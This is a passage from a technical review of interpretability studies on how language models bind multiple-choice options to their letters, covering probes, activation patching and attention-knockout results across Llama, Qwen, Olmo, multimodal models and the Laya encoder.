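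Feng and Steinhardt found a similar effect when they moved one pair's tag in a plane and left the other pair's tag fixed. When the two tags were close together, the model could hardly tell the pairs apart and accuracy fell to about 50%. When they were far apart, accuracy was high, even for combinations of tags that the model had not produced itself. If the tags for neighbouring items in a long list lie close together, the model will confuse their positions in the same way, but the experiments used only two or three pairs.

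Applying this to lettered options is an inference, and token order matters. In the text about Alice, "France" comes after "Alice", so the vector at "France" can also hold information about her. In a lettered list, the letter comes before the content, so a model can't find the letter token through the content bound to it. This kind of lookup could work only at a later token, such as the end of the option, where both are available. A direct pointer to the letter would amount to passing on the letter itself.

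The tests in *MIB* used four options, of which only B and C are in the middle, so they reveal little about this problem. Its developers have prepared versions of the colour questions with two to ten options for future work. If models rely mainly on position, their mistakes on the longer lists should fall close to the right answer, such as E or G instead of F. A patch that carries over only the position should also become less reliable for the middle options.

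### Training data and the emergence of binding

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied why a model would develop an abstract index at all. They trained small networks from scratch, mostly on patterns such as ABA and ABB, but also on a binding task. Each sequence in that task contained two pairs and then repeated one entity, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network could not memorize the answers. None of the tasks involved lettered options.

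To test for binding IDs, the researchers averaged the last-token vectors separately for questions about the first pair and about the second. Then they subtracted one average and added the other. In a transformer trained on varied data, this made the network give the other pair's attribute every time, even for entities that had not contributed to the averages.

They also used patching to separate the place in the list from the attribute. For the place, they compared "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The answer is "friendly" in both, but Alice's pair is first in one and second in the other. If a head carries the place, patching it from the first sequence into the second should push the network towards "tall". The effect came mainly from two heads in the lowest layer. To find the heads that carry the attribute itself, the researchers swapped only the attributes,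 and the effect was spread over heads several layers higher up. This network therefore works out the place first and then retrieves the item, as the index hypothesis proposes for letters.

The exchange of averages worked less well when the training data was less diverse. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it changed the answer in the predicted way in 23% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for all larger vocabularies. The success rate also fell from 100% to 44% as the share of tokens that appeared only as entities or only as attributes rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers say they tested the networks trained with these fixed roles on sequences that reversed them, so some of this drop may come from sequences that the networks could not handle even without an intervention.

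Option letters are an extreme case of low diversity, because A almost always labels the first option. This suggests that models mix letter with position, as Chinchilla's "Nth item" feature seems to. But the comparison is loose, because Li and Webb restricted each token to one role, entity or attribute, and not to one place in the list. A closer test would be to train small models on lettered lists and vary how often the letters appear out of order.

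The researchers also exchanged the averages in a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives the whole sequence at once, and its answer changed every time. Any network that solves this task has to determine whether the last token matches the first or the second entity, and exchanging that information will change the answer however the network computes it. A changed answer therefore shows that the network uses an index of some kind, but not that attention heads look items up by it.

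The results of these tests can also depend on how long a model has been trained. On the ABA and ABB patterns, large networks with a small vocabulary reached high accuracy well before the corresponding intervention worked. They seem to have first relied on simple token statistics and developed an abstract solution much later. A language model might likewise learn to answer with A to D before it has an index that is separate from the letters. Researchers could look for this by repeating the position and letter patches on Olmo checkpoints saved before and after the jump in its accuracy on Colors.

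## Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and the timing of the choice

A model must choose an option before it can pass on that option's place in the list. Patches at the final position show in which layer the result arrives there, but the model could have made the choice at an earlier token, such as the end of the last option. In a study published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wong and colleagues looked for traces of the choice at these earlier tokens in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They conclude that both models choose an option by its content soon after the end of the list and only find its letter shortly before answering.

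The evidence that the letter comes late at the tokens after the list is fairly good. The early choice is less certain, because the evidence for it comes mainly from probes, and the patching experiments that test it give mixed results.

### What letter tokens can reveal by elimination

The researchers used their modified version of Colors, in which the prompt gives the colour of "this object", and ARC-Easy, the easier part of a collection of school science questions. They first plotted the vectors using principal component analysis, which reduces them to the few directions along which they vary most. The plots showed clear patterns on Colors. The patterns were fainter on 200 random ARC-Easy questions, but there were hints of a separation between right and wrong options at the letter tokens in layers such as 12 in Llama and 20 in Qwen.

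This is possible even though the causal mask prevents the model's activations at a letter from depending on the content after it. The model can record at each letter whether an earlier option was right, and if one was, the letter's own option must be wrong. Suppose that each letter is right equally often and that the model keeps this record perfectly. The record is empty at A, but at D it determines whether the option is right, because D is right exactly when the other three are wrong. A classifier that uses only this record would rank a random right option above a random wrong one 85% of the time, counting ties as half.

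That percentage is the AUC (area under the curve), the usual score for such classifiers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An AUC of 0.85 at the letter tokens would therefore be no evidence that a letter's token carries information about whether its own option is right.

### Correctness signals at the option boundaries

The newline after an option is a better place to look, because the model has read the question and the whole option by then. Wong and colleagues trained linear probes on ARC-Easy to predict from the vector at this newline whether the option was right. When they applied the probes to Colors without retraining, the AUC was 1.0 in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. Layers are numbered from 0, so both ranges extend to the last layer.

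A probe that had only learned facts about school science would have failed on colours, so the transfer suggests that the models represent the right option in a similar way in both tasks. The meaning of that representation is less certain. On Colors, the right option repeats a word from the prompt, so a direction that represents "fits the question" would separate the options as well as one that represents "correct". When a model answers correctly, the right option is also the one it chooses, so testing on questions it gets wrong would show whether the probe tracks correctness or the model's choice.

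Kamath and colleagues tried to trace the source of such a mark in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On their question about the end of World War II, the "correct answer" features on 1945 seemed to combine features for that year, in the context of the war's end, with features on the relevant words of the question. They couldn't trace the connection between the tokens further because too much of it lay in the part of the activations that their features didn't capture.

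Kamath and colleagues made more progress with a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They found that certain heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the stated colour back to "banana" when the two fit, while discordance heads do so when they clash. They found no clear sign that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with "yellow". When they weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no. The end of an option could acquire its mark in the same way, through heads that attend back to the question when the option fits it, though Kamath and colleagues did not show this for multiple-choice questions.

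### The winner's place and the winner's letter

To find out when the model chooses among the options it has marked, Wong and colleagues trained a second kind of probe, which assigns a vector to one of four classes, and applied it to tokens after the last option. On ordinary prompts, the first class can mean either "A" or "first option", and nothing makes the probe distinguish between them.

The researchers therefore tested the same probe on ARC-Easy prompts with rearranged letters. In the corn example, the options might now be C yellow, A grey, D blue and B pink. If the probe detects the chosen option's position, it will still predict its first class, but if it detects the letter, it will predict the third, which stood for C in training.

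The probes could read the option's place in the list right after the last option, but they could read its letter only near the final position, where the model is about to answer. This agrees with the evidence for an ordering index and with the results from Olmo, where a patch that changes the option takes effect several layers before one that changes the symbols.

The probe follows place over letter, but this doesn't prove that the letter is absent at the end of the list. Place and letter always matched in the training prompts, so the probe may have learned only the stronger signal.

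A signal in a transformer can also be early in two senses, by appearing at an earlier token or in an earlier layer. The end of the list comes before the final position in the prompt, but both tokens pass through the same layers, and each layer can only use information about other tokens from the layer before. If the chosen option becomes readable at the end of the list in layer 20, the final position can't use it before layer 21. By then, the final position may already have gathered the same information directly from the options. A signal at an earlier token is a step towards the answer only if it appears in an early enough layer and a later token uses it.

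### Moving the mark to another option

Patching can test whether the model uses the marks at the option boundaries. Wong and colleagues changed the vector at a newline only along the direction w that the correctness probe had learned:

patched = corrupted + (s_clean − s_corrupted) · w

Here s is the vector's component along the unit vector w. If s is 5 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, the patch adds 6w and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

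The corrupted prompt has the right answer at another letter, so the researchers had to decide which newlines to match. Take a clean prompt that starts with A yellow and B grey, where the model answers A. They could corrupt it in two ways:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A yellow | B grey | A |
| Content moved | A grey | B yellow | B |
| Letters moved | B yellow | A grey | B |

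Both corrupted prompts contain the same two lines, in opposite order. Content-aligned patching copies the value from the clean line "A yellow" to the line with the same color, "B yellow". Symbol-aligned patching copies it to the line with the same letter, "A grey". In each case, the value from the other clean line is patched by the same rule. The researchers also repeated each patch with the whole vector. The table gives the recovery scores for the logit of the clean answer (A in this example).

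| Model and corrupted prompt | One direction, symbol-aligned | One direction, content-aligned | Whole vector, symbol-aligned | Whole vector, content-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters moved | 0.870 | −0.010 | 0.937 | 1.020 |
| Llama, content moved | 0.747 | −0.281 | 0.178 | 0.702 |
| Qwen, letters moved | 0.450 | 0.047 | 0.717 | 0.760 |
| Qwen, content moved | 0.380 | −0.003 | 0.910 | 0.713 |

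Patching along the single direction works when the patches are aligned by symbol but not when they are aligned by content. Wong and colleagues infer that this small part of the vector is tied to the symbol, while the whole vector also holds rich information about the content.

A simpler explanation for the failure of the content-aligned patches is that yellow is the right option in both runs, so its newline should have about the same correctness value in both. Replacing one high value with another changes almost nothing, so the score stays near zero whatever the signal is attached to. The symbol-aligned patch gives grey a high value and yellow a low one. This moves the mark of correctness from yellow to grey, and the model's answer tends to follow. A plain mark for "this option is right", with no special link to the letter, would produce the same pattern. Only the −0.281 in Llama doesn't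 fit, because a patch along w can have an effect only if the two values differ. The direction may therefore also carry a little information about something else, such as the option's position.

On this reading, the symbol-aligned scores are still the best evidence in the study that the marks matter. In Llama, changing a single coordinate at the newlines recovers 75% to 87% of the clean answer's logit, but the effect is much weaker in Qwen. A score of 0.4 doesn't show how often the answer changes, and a patch that only does damage could score about the same.

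### The letter at the end of its option

Wong and colleagues don't emphasise one result from the whole-vector patches. When they moved only the letters and aligned the patch by content, the score was 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. In the example, the newline after "B yellow" receives the vector from the newline after "A yellow". The content and its place in the list are the same, and yellow is right in both. Only the letter before it differs, yet the patch brings back the answer A.

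The newline must therefore contain information about its own option's letter that influences the answer. Feng and Steinhardt found the same in Tulu 13B, but with the question after the options, whereas here it comes first, as it usually does. The model might copy the letter straight from the newline, or it might use the information stored there to find the token A and copy that. In either case, the newline must pass on more than the option's place in the list, because "first option" would lead back to B in the corrupted prompt.

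This complicates the account in which a model chooses first and binds afterwards. The link between yellow and its letter seems to exist at the end of the option, before the model has read the rest of the list. Near the final position, the model may only be retrieving a letter that it has already stored with the content. Wong and colleagues say that their results don't require the newline to represent the output symbol explicitly. That claim holds for the one-direction patches, but it is hard to reconcile with a score of 1.02 when only the letters have moved.

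One score fits none of these explanations. When the researchers moved the content and patched Llama's whole vectors by symbol, the score was only 0.178, compared with 0.747 for the single direction, although the whole vector includes that direction. They suggest that the whole vector clashes with its new surroundings, since the vector from "A yellow" now follows "A grey". But it also follows "A grey" when they move the letters, and that score is 0.937. Qwen shows no such drop, scoring 0.910 with the same patch. Wong and colleagues conclude that the two models store their summaries of the options differently. The results support little more than that, since they cover only two models and include one unexplained exception.

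### Patching the winner after the last option

The researchers then patched the directions that the four-class probe uses to read the winner:

patched = corrupted + P(clean − corrupted)

The matrix P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the space spanned by the probe's four weight vectors. This space has at most four dimensions, out of thousands in the residual stream.

The patch had almost no effect at the end of the list, even though the winner can be decoded there with the probe, and almost none at the word "Answer". The score began to rise at the colon and jumped at the opening bracket, the last token before the model gives its letter. It exceeded 1 at the bracket, meaning that the clean answer had a higher logit in the patched run than in the clean run.

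The success at the bracket is not very surprising. The model computes its output directly from the patched vector at this final position, so a direction that separates A from B there in a late layer is likely to affect their logits. A patch at the end of the list can work only if a later token uses the patched information. The contrast shows that the model doesn't depend on this part of the earlier vector, but it can't establish when the model chose its answer.

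Wong and colleagues accept that the signal at the end of the list does not control the answer by itself. They propose that the word "Answer" and the tokens after it cause the model to convert its information about the options into a form that determines the output. But if no later computation uses the earlier signal, their term "early commitment" is too strong.

The signal could be a by-product. After comparing the last option with the question, the network may hold information about the winner at that position that no later step uses. Chen (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, found something comparable in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Some features differed reliably between the models' right and wrong predictions, but suppressing most of them had almost no effect on accuracy. Suppressing features associated only with uncertainty, by contrast, lowered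 accuracy severely. This shows that a signal can be easy to read and still have little effect on accuracy, but the parallel is loose because Chen studied whether the model's own answer was right, not marks on single options.

It is also possible that the model uses the signal but has copies of it elsewhere. When the researchers patch the end of the list in the corn example, the words "yellow" and "grey" keep their own vectors, and so do most of the newlines. The final position can still read the marks there and produce the same answer. Other heads may also compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop it from repeating a name from earlier in a text, but on fewer than half as many once they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that later heads begin to attend to the name when earlier ones stop.

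A third possibility is that the patch missed the directions that affect the model's answer. Wong and colleagues trained their directions only to read the winner, whereas *MIB*, which uses a formula of the same form, trains them to change the model's answer. The directions that make a property easiest to read may not be the ones that later layers respond to, so a failed patch along a probe's directions is weaker evidence than a failed patch of the whole vector would be. Wong and colleagues also warn against treating the success of one probe's patch and the failure of the other's as a difference in "causal reality", since the two patches change different numbers of dimensions.

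Together, the two sets of patches favour the second possibility, or something close to it. Moving the mark between individual options changes the answer, at least in Llama, while changing the summary after the last option doesn't. We would expect this if the model evaluates each option early but chooses late, by reading the options separately at the final position and comparing them there.

### Prompts with the options before the question

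If a model needed the marks on the options to answer, it should fail when it can't create them. The forum post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* tests this by putting the question after the options, so no option token can hold a mark for the right answer.

The post adds an argument that applies even when the question comes first. Suppose a model has to say which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is "rock". Whether rock is right depends on the second option, which the model hasn't read yet, so a mark at the end of the first option can't be reliable. A summary at the end of the list can be, because the model has seen both hands by then, so this argument doesn't count against the winner signal of Wong and colleagues. Moving the question below the options rules out both the mark and the summary.

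The author tried Llama models of several sizes on four sets of questions: ARC-Easy, additions of one-digit numbers, definitions for which the model has to find the right word, and a test that merely asks which option is a given word. For a closer look, the author chose three combinations in which the model scored at least 90% with the question in either place:

| Model | Questions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | ARC-Easy |
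| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Definitions |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Word matching |

On ARC-Easy, the 70B model answered 98.6% of items correctly when the question came before the options and 91.8% when it came after them. The model evidently doesn't need marks on the options most of the time, but its error rate was almost six times as high with the question last.

In all three combinations, moving the question hardly changed which heads together account for at least 80% of the direct effect on the right answer, and the top heads stayed in the same order. This overlap is the post's main evidence that models don't rely mostly on marks.

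The way the author selected the three combinations weakens this conclusion. Requiring 90% in both orders kept the cases in which a model does well without marks and dropped those in which it may need them. In one of the four tests, putting the question last reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 91.6% to 55.2% and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 98% to 85.6%. The post calls the difference between the two orders "pretty small", which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 36 points. The post is right that the difference sometimes goes the other way, as the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 41.8% to 74.8% in one test.

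A large drop doesn't prove that the model used marks either. Questions normally come before their options in training data, so the reversed order is unfamiliar, and a model that processes the options before the question may store less useful information about each one.

The author also acknowledges that the results cover only direct effects in the Llama 3 family, so the overlap may be limited to the last steps, where the model goes from the chosen option to its letter.

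### Two reasons to attend to the same newline

Both studies used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, so the model alone can't explain why their conclusions differ. When the question comes first, moving the correctness mark to another option changes the model's answer. Nearly the same heads carry out the final step when the question comes last and no mark is possible.

The two findings are compatible if the heads can attend to an option for more than one reason. Attention scores are sums, to which different pairs of query and key features can contribute independently. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to complete the name "Aunt Mary Sue" for the second time. The relevant heads attend to "Sue" both because it followed "Mary" earlier and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. On the multiple-choice question about World War II, the heads generally tended to attend to correct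 answers, and this tendency became stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

A head that attends to the newline after the right option could likewise respond to the mark there and, separately, to a match between the option's content and the question. When the question comes last, only the match remains. As an invented example, suppose the mark and the match each add 3 to the right option's score, while the other three options stay at 0. The right option then gets 99% of the head's attention to the four newlines with both, and 87% with the match alone. The same head would favor the right option in both orders, but less reliably when the question comes last. *Listening to the Wise Few* shows that a single head's match between the final position and these newlines can often be enough to pick the right option, but the score for that match can't separate the mark from the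 content, because both are part of the key.

Nobody has yet measured the two contributions separately. Wong and colleagues changed the residual stream but not individual heads, and they leave open whether intervening on heads would also separate the choice from the binding. The forum post ranks heads but never changes their inputs. One could combine the two approaches in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by giving all four newlines the same correctness value in ordinary prompts, so that no option stands out. If accuracy fell to about its level when the question comes last, the correctness marks would account for the advantage of the usual order. If accuracy hardly changed, the model would not need the marks even when they were available, and the signal that probes detect so easily would matter much less than the patches suggest.

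## Blocking attention between the tokens of an option

Patching has shown that the newline after an option can encode the option's letter and whether the option is correct. It doesn't show which later tokens use information from that newline, or whether the final position gets the letter from the newline or from the letter token. Attention knockout can test this because it blocks attention from one token to another, while patching changes the vector at a single token.

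For the corn item, the two main accounts of binding predict opposite results:

| Blocked links | If the model looks up the letter at the letter token | If it copies the letter from the end of the option |
|---|---|---|
| Final position to the four letters | Fails | Still correct |
| Each option's content and newline to its letter | Still correct | Fails |

Apparently nobody has published this test for a text-only decoder. It would also need care, because information can travel indirectly through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this problem in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. When the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to the question, the question's content still reached it through the tokens in between, such as the closing punctuation, so the knockout measured only what the direct link added. On the corn item, information about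 the letter A could reach the final colon through the word "Answer" in the same way. Blocking these intermediate tokens as well would close the indirect route, but the paper reports that this broader knockout gave less clean results.

### Knockouts in decoder models

The published decoder studies block coarser links than those between the tokens of an option. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested whether option tokens need to attend to the passage that a question is about. They used 21 Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma 2 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In their prompts, the passage came first, followed by the question and the options. They blocked attention from every option token to every passage token and don't mention limiting this to certain layers. The final position could still attend to both the passage and the options.

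| Questions | Passage first | Passage first, options blocked from it | Passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 39.1% | 30.5% | 32.9% |
| SciQ (science) | 94.2% | 60.9% | 86.9% |
| RACE, middle school | 74.3% | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| RACE, high school | 69.5% | 38.9% | 48.8% |
| Average | 69.3% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

The last column shows a natural version of the same block, since the causal mask stops the option tokens from attending to a passage that comes after them. Accuracy in this order was nearly the same as when Ok and Lee left the passage out. The knockout lowered accuracy by another 12 points, and missing information from the passage can't explain that part of the drop. The knockout probably also hurt accuracy by producing option vectors unlike any that occurred in training. The 27-point drop from the knockout therefore overstates how much the models rely on this route.

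The difference of about 15 points between the two natural orders is a better estimate, unless it comes from the models' lack of practice with the unusual order. Ok and Lee found that five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. They also tested models without a causal mask. Encoders such as BERT had a gap of just 0.02 points, but this means little because they seem to answer these questions close to chance. Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt in both directions before it answers, is a more useful comparison and had a gap of 2.3 points.

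Ok and Lee also tried to improve accuracy on the prompts with the passage last. They took the vectors at the option tokens from a run with the passage first and inserted them in the upper half of the network. Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%. Decoders therefore seem to compare each option with the passage partly at the option's tokens, where Wong and colleagues found their correctness marks. These experiments concern how the model chooses an option, though, and don't show how it gets from that option to its letter.

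Two studies of models that process images or video traced where the information goes next. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) used knockout on LLaVA-1.5-13B with questions that offer a true and a false option. Information from the rest of the question reached both options in the lower layers, and information from the options reached the last position in higher layers.

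Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, found a similar order in models that answer questions about videos, with lettered options such as "(A) Wear jacket". On questions that the model had answered correctly, they blocked attention links in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of its answer. Blocking attention from the last position to the correct option lowered this probability, mainly in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the question's other words had little effect. Blocking it to the wrong option raised the probability, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the choice becoming easier.

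They give exact figures for blocking the last position from the whole question, including its options. The following changes are for questions about opposite actions, such as putting on or taking off a jacket:

| Model | Layers 11–15 | Layers 16–20 | Layers 21–25 | Layers 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B (40 layers) | −4.6% | −21.7% | −28.4% | −5.7% |
| Mini-InternVL 4B (32 layers) | −5.9% | −30.8% | −46.8% | −14.1% |
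| VideoLLaMA3 7B (28 layers) | +1.9% | −2.7% | −16.2% | −19.1% |

When Kim and colleagues blocked links in a single layer, the probability hardly changed, because the information could get through in neighbouring layers. Blocking them across windows of 5, 9 and 13 layers produced large drops in every case.

Kim and colleagues also ran the reverse test on the 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT, keeping only the links that had seemed important, 42% of the total. The last position could then read the question and options only in layers 16 to 25. Accuracy on TVBench, a set of video questions, was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the intact model and 40.1% when they blocked the same number of links at random. The model can therefore gather what it needs from the options within about ten layers. But the researchers always blocked an option's letter and text together, so their results don't show which of the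 two the last position reads.

An experiment on Llama-3 comes closer to separating them, although it redirects attention instead of blocking it. Sun and colleagues used persuasive passages that made the model switch to a wrong option. In head L17 H24, they restored only the attention pattern from a run without the passage and left the head's values unchanged. The probability of the right option rose by 42.1 points on average, compared with 47.3 when they restored the head's whole output. Most of the head's influence therefore depends on where it attends. It attends mainly to the newline at the end of an option.

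This is good evidence for a route from the end of the chosen option to the final position. To check that changes in lower layers act through this route, Sun and colleagues patched those layers while holding the attention patterns of L17 H24 and similar heads fixed. Fixing the patterns suppressed the changes in the answer. However, L17 H24 may copy only the option's place in the list, and a later head may still look up the letter at the letter token.

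### An encoder that scores a marker for each option

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, blocked attention within single options, but in a very different kind of model, a 28-layer encoder called Laya with 421 million parameters. Its input contains a question, a list of options and the text that the question is about. Each option is a short name and a one-sentence description, written as "name: description" and preceded by a marker token. Laya computes a score at every marker in a single pass and answers with the highest-scoring option.

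Laya has no causal mask, so a marker can attend to the name and description that follow it, and the options can attend to the text at the end of the input. Laya also doesn't generate a letter. Each marker already stands for one option, so the model needs no step from an option's content to its symbol. Unlike the letter "A", a name such as "billing" also suggests which messages belong to the option. The study therefore tests something other than symbol binding: whether an option's score comes from its name or its description, and which attention links carry that information.

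To separate the two, the researchers moved each name to the next option's description. In this invented example, a customer complains about being charged twice:

| Description | Original name | Name after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and invoices | billing | other |
| Faults and error messages | technical | billing |
| Anything else | other | technical |

The right answer is still the option about payments, now named "other". A model that follows names picks the option about faults, because that option is now named "billing".

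Khan and colleagues ran this test on 951 questions about departments, topics, hardware failures and sentiment. They compared the released model with two versions they had fine-tuned. For one of these, they added training examples with the names replaced or moved to other descriptions.

| Version of Laya | Accuracy with original names | Follows the name after the swap | Follows the description after the swap |
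|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.9% | 52.7% | 29.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4% | 58.8% | 33.1% |
| Fine-tuned with randomised names | 87.5% | 10.9% | 82.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions can't show this difference, because the fine-tuned model answers almost as well with only an option's name or only its description. Its accuracy fell by only 2.6 points without any descriptions and by 1.2 points with letters in place of the names.

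The rates depend strongly on the questions. The fine-tuned model followed the name in 42% of the swaps about departments but in 94% of those about sentiment, where the names were "positive", "negative" and "neutral". All the questions are synthetic. One language model wrote the texts and labelled them in a second pass, and a different model later agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels. The inputs are also short, averaging 101 tokens. Two thirds of Laya's layers can attend to only 64 tokens on either side, so information may take other routes in longer texts.

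### The route from the name to the marker

The researchers ran the knockouts on 80 questions of each kind, on which the fine-tuned model followed the name 66.9% of the time. They blocked one type of link at a time, in all 16 heads of each chosen layer. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Blocked links | Layers | Follows the name after the swap | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9% | 90.3% |
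| Marker to its option's name | 14–17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's name | All | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| Marker to its option's description | 14–17 | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the question | 14–17 | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| Marker to the other options | 14–17 | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the text | All | 64.1% | 90.3% |
| Name to its description | All | 71.9% | 87.8% |
| Description to its name | All | 71.6% | 89.1% |

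Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 removes about three quarters of the model's tendency to follow the names. The researchers had selected components using the questions about departments and topics, so they checked the result on the questions about failures and sentiment. The share of answers that followed the right description rose from 23.1% to 77.5% on these questions, so the blocking does more than confuse the model. Blocking attention to the descriptions had the opposite effect. The markers seem to attend to both parts of an option in the same few layers, and the stronger signal determines the answer.

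The other links serve as controls. Blocking any one of them changed the rate of name-following by at most 5.9 points in every four-layer window, so cutting attention doesn't by itself cause the large effect. The controls are less clear-cut when the block covers every layer. Stopping the names and descriptions from attending to other options then raised name-following to about 76% and lowered accuracy to 86.6%.

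The markers don't need to attend to the text in any layer. The model can't classify a message without using its text, so the names and descriptions presumably attend to the text, and the markers then get the result from them. This is another relay, and it resembles what Ok and Lee found in decoders, where much of the comparison takes place at the option tokens.

Attention between a name and its description was unnecessary, so the name doesn't reach the marker through the description. In Tulu 13B, by contrast, Feng and Steinhardt found that the letter is stored at the end of its option. Laya needs this storage less because its marker can attend to both parts directly.

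### Single heads, attention weights and patching

No single head accounts for the route. Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 448 heads in turn with its average over other inputs. The largest effect on name-following was 8.8 points, which is within the noise for one head on only 80 questions. Removing the ten strongest heads together lowered name-following on failures and sentiment from 75.0% to 66.9%, while removing ten random heads lowered it to 73.6%. Removing the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but also lowered accuracy with the original names from 90.3% to 41.9%.

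In the decoder studies, a few heads had much larger effects. The difference may come partly from the methods, since averaging a head's output removes everything the head does, while the knockout removes one link from many heads at once. The route could also be redundant. Blocking the links to the names in layer 16 alone lowered name-following by 41.2 points, but no single layer matched the effect of blocking them across the whole window.

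A head's attention weights were a poor guide to its causal effect. Two heads had almost the same effect on the difference between the scores of the two competing options (3.8 and 3.7 logits), but one directed 72% of its attention from the markers to their own names and the other almost none. Across all heads, the correlation between attention to the name and causal effect was 0.01. The correlation was higher by layer (0.73), although this figure comes from only 13 overlapping windows. Several decoder studies name heads after the tokens they attend to, and this result is a reason to check such labels by intervention.

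Patching then showed when the name's information arrives. The researchers copied vectors from the run with the original names into the run with swapped names. The table gives the recovery scores for the lead of the right option, on departments and topics:

| Patched tokens | After layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
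| Names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Descriptions | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Up to layer 15, restoring the names repairs most of the damage, since their information hasn't fully reached the markers. From layer 16 on, restoring the markers works better, and by layer 24 the names no longer matter. On failures and sentiment, the shift to the markers happens slightly later, with a score of 0.70 after layer 16 and 0.96 after layer 20.

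These scores alone suggest that something moves from the names to the markers around layer 16. Together with the knockouts, they show that it moves along the direct link and not through the descriptions. No study has yet combined the two methods this way for the letters in a decoder.

The knockouts also help avoid mistaking information that a probe can detect for information that the model uses. After layer 0, a probe could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy, but blocking attention from markers to names in layers 0 to 7 changed name-following by at most 0.6 points. The decision depended on information that reached the markers in much later layers.

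### Name-following after training with randomised names

The version of Laya trained with randomised names mostly follows the descriptions. Training may have removed the route by which names affect its answers, or it may only have given the descriptions more influence. To find out which, the researchers blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. Name-following rose from 11.2% to 55.9%. In a second model, trained the same way but without questions about failures or sentiment, it rose from 15.9% to 58.1%. With the block in all layers, it reached 68.8% in both models.

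The old route therefore still exists, but a stronger signal from the descriptions normally outweighs it. The names have some influence even when both links are open, since blocking the links to the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered the remaining name-following from 11.2% to 4.7%. This suggests that the model doesn't use the names only as a fallback when it can't read the descriptions.

A further test confirms that this route carries the names. With all descriptions deleted, the first of these two models still answered 83.0% of the 951 questions correctly. Blocking the links to the names in the same four layers reduced its accuracy to 24.8%.

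The conflict between names and descriptions during training caused the drop in name-following. Replacing names with neutral strings, such as letters or numbers, left name-following at 51.6%, while moving names to other descriptions reduced it to 6.8%. The change isn't confined to the layers where information moves from the names to the markers. Copying either the lower or the upper half of the encoder from the model trained with randomised names into the ordinary fine-tuned model produced about two thirds of the full reduction. In the pair of models trained without failures and sentiment, the halves produced only 21% and 45% of the full reduction.

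### Failed predictions

The study, a preprint dated 23 November 2026, covers only one architecture. Within that architecture, the main result is fairly stable. In all five versions of Laya that the researchers tested with knockouts, the most effective window was layers 14 to 17 or 16 to 19. But every knockout puts the network into states that did not occur in training, and the researchers don't know how far another method would shift the window's boundaries.

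Khan and colleagues wrote down 12 testable predictions before running the experiments, and 9 failed. They had expected the markers to read the names in layers 0 to 7. They had also expected the ten strongest heads to account for at least half of the total effect, but those heads accounted for 29%. Finally, they had expected accuracy to fall by more than 30 points when they removed the two extra layers between the encoder and the scores, but it fell by only 0.9 points.

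The measurements stand despite the failed predictions. Reporting the failures makes it less likely that the researchers fitted their account to the results, although no third party had recorded the predictions in advance. The failures also show how hard it is to guess such a mechanism from related models. The researchers based their predictions on the layout of the input and on earlier work on BERT-style encoders, which resemble Laya far more than any decoder does. Laya's layer numbers and its many weak heads are therefore a poor guide to how a model that answers with a letter processes its options.

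## How the findings differ across model families and sizes

Chinchilla and Olmo 0724 7B Instruct both have an important head in layer 24, but the matching number is a coincidence. Chinchilla has 80 layers and Olmo has 32, so layer 24 is 30% of the way up Chinchilla and 75% of the way up Olmo. The table therefore gives relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. These percentages were calculated for this report and don't come from the papers.

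| Model | Layers | Decisive information reaches the final position | The letter's score rises | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 80 | 24 (30%) | 40 (50%) | Effects of single heads |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | 15–21 (38–53%) | 23–32 (58–80%) | Patching; vocabulary projection |
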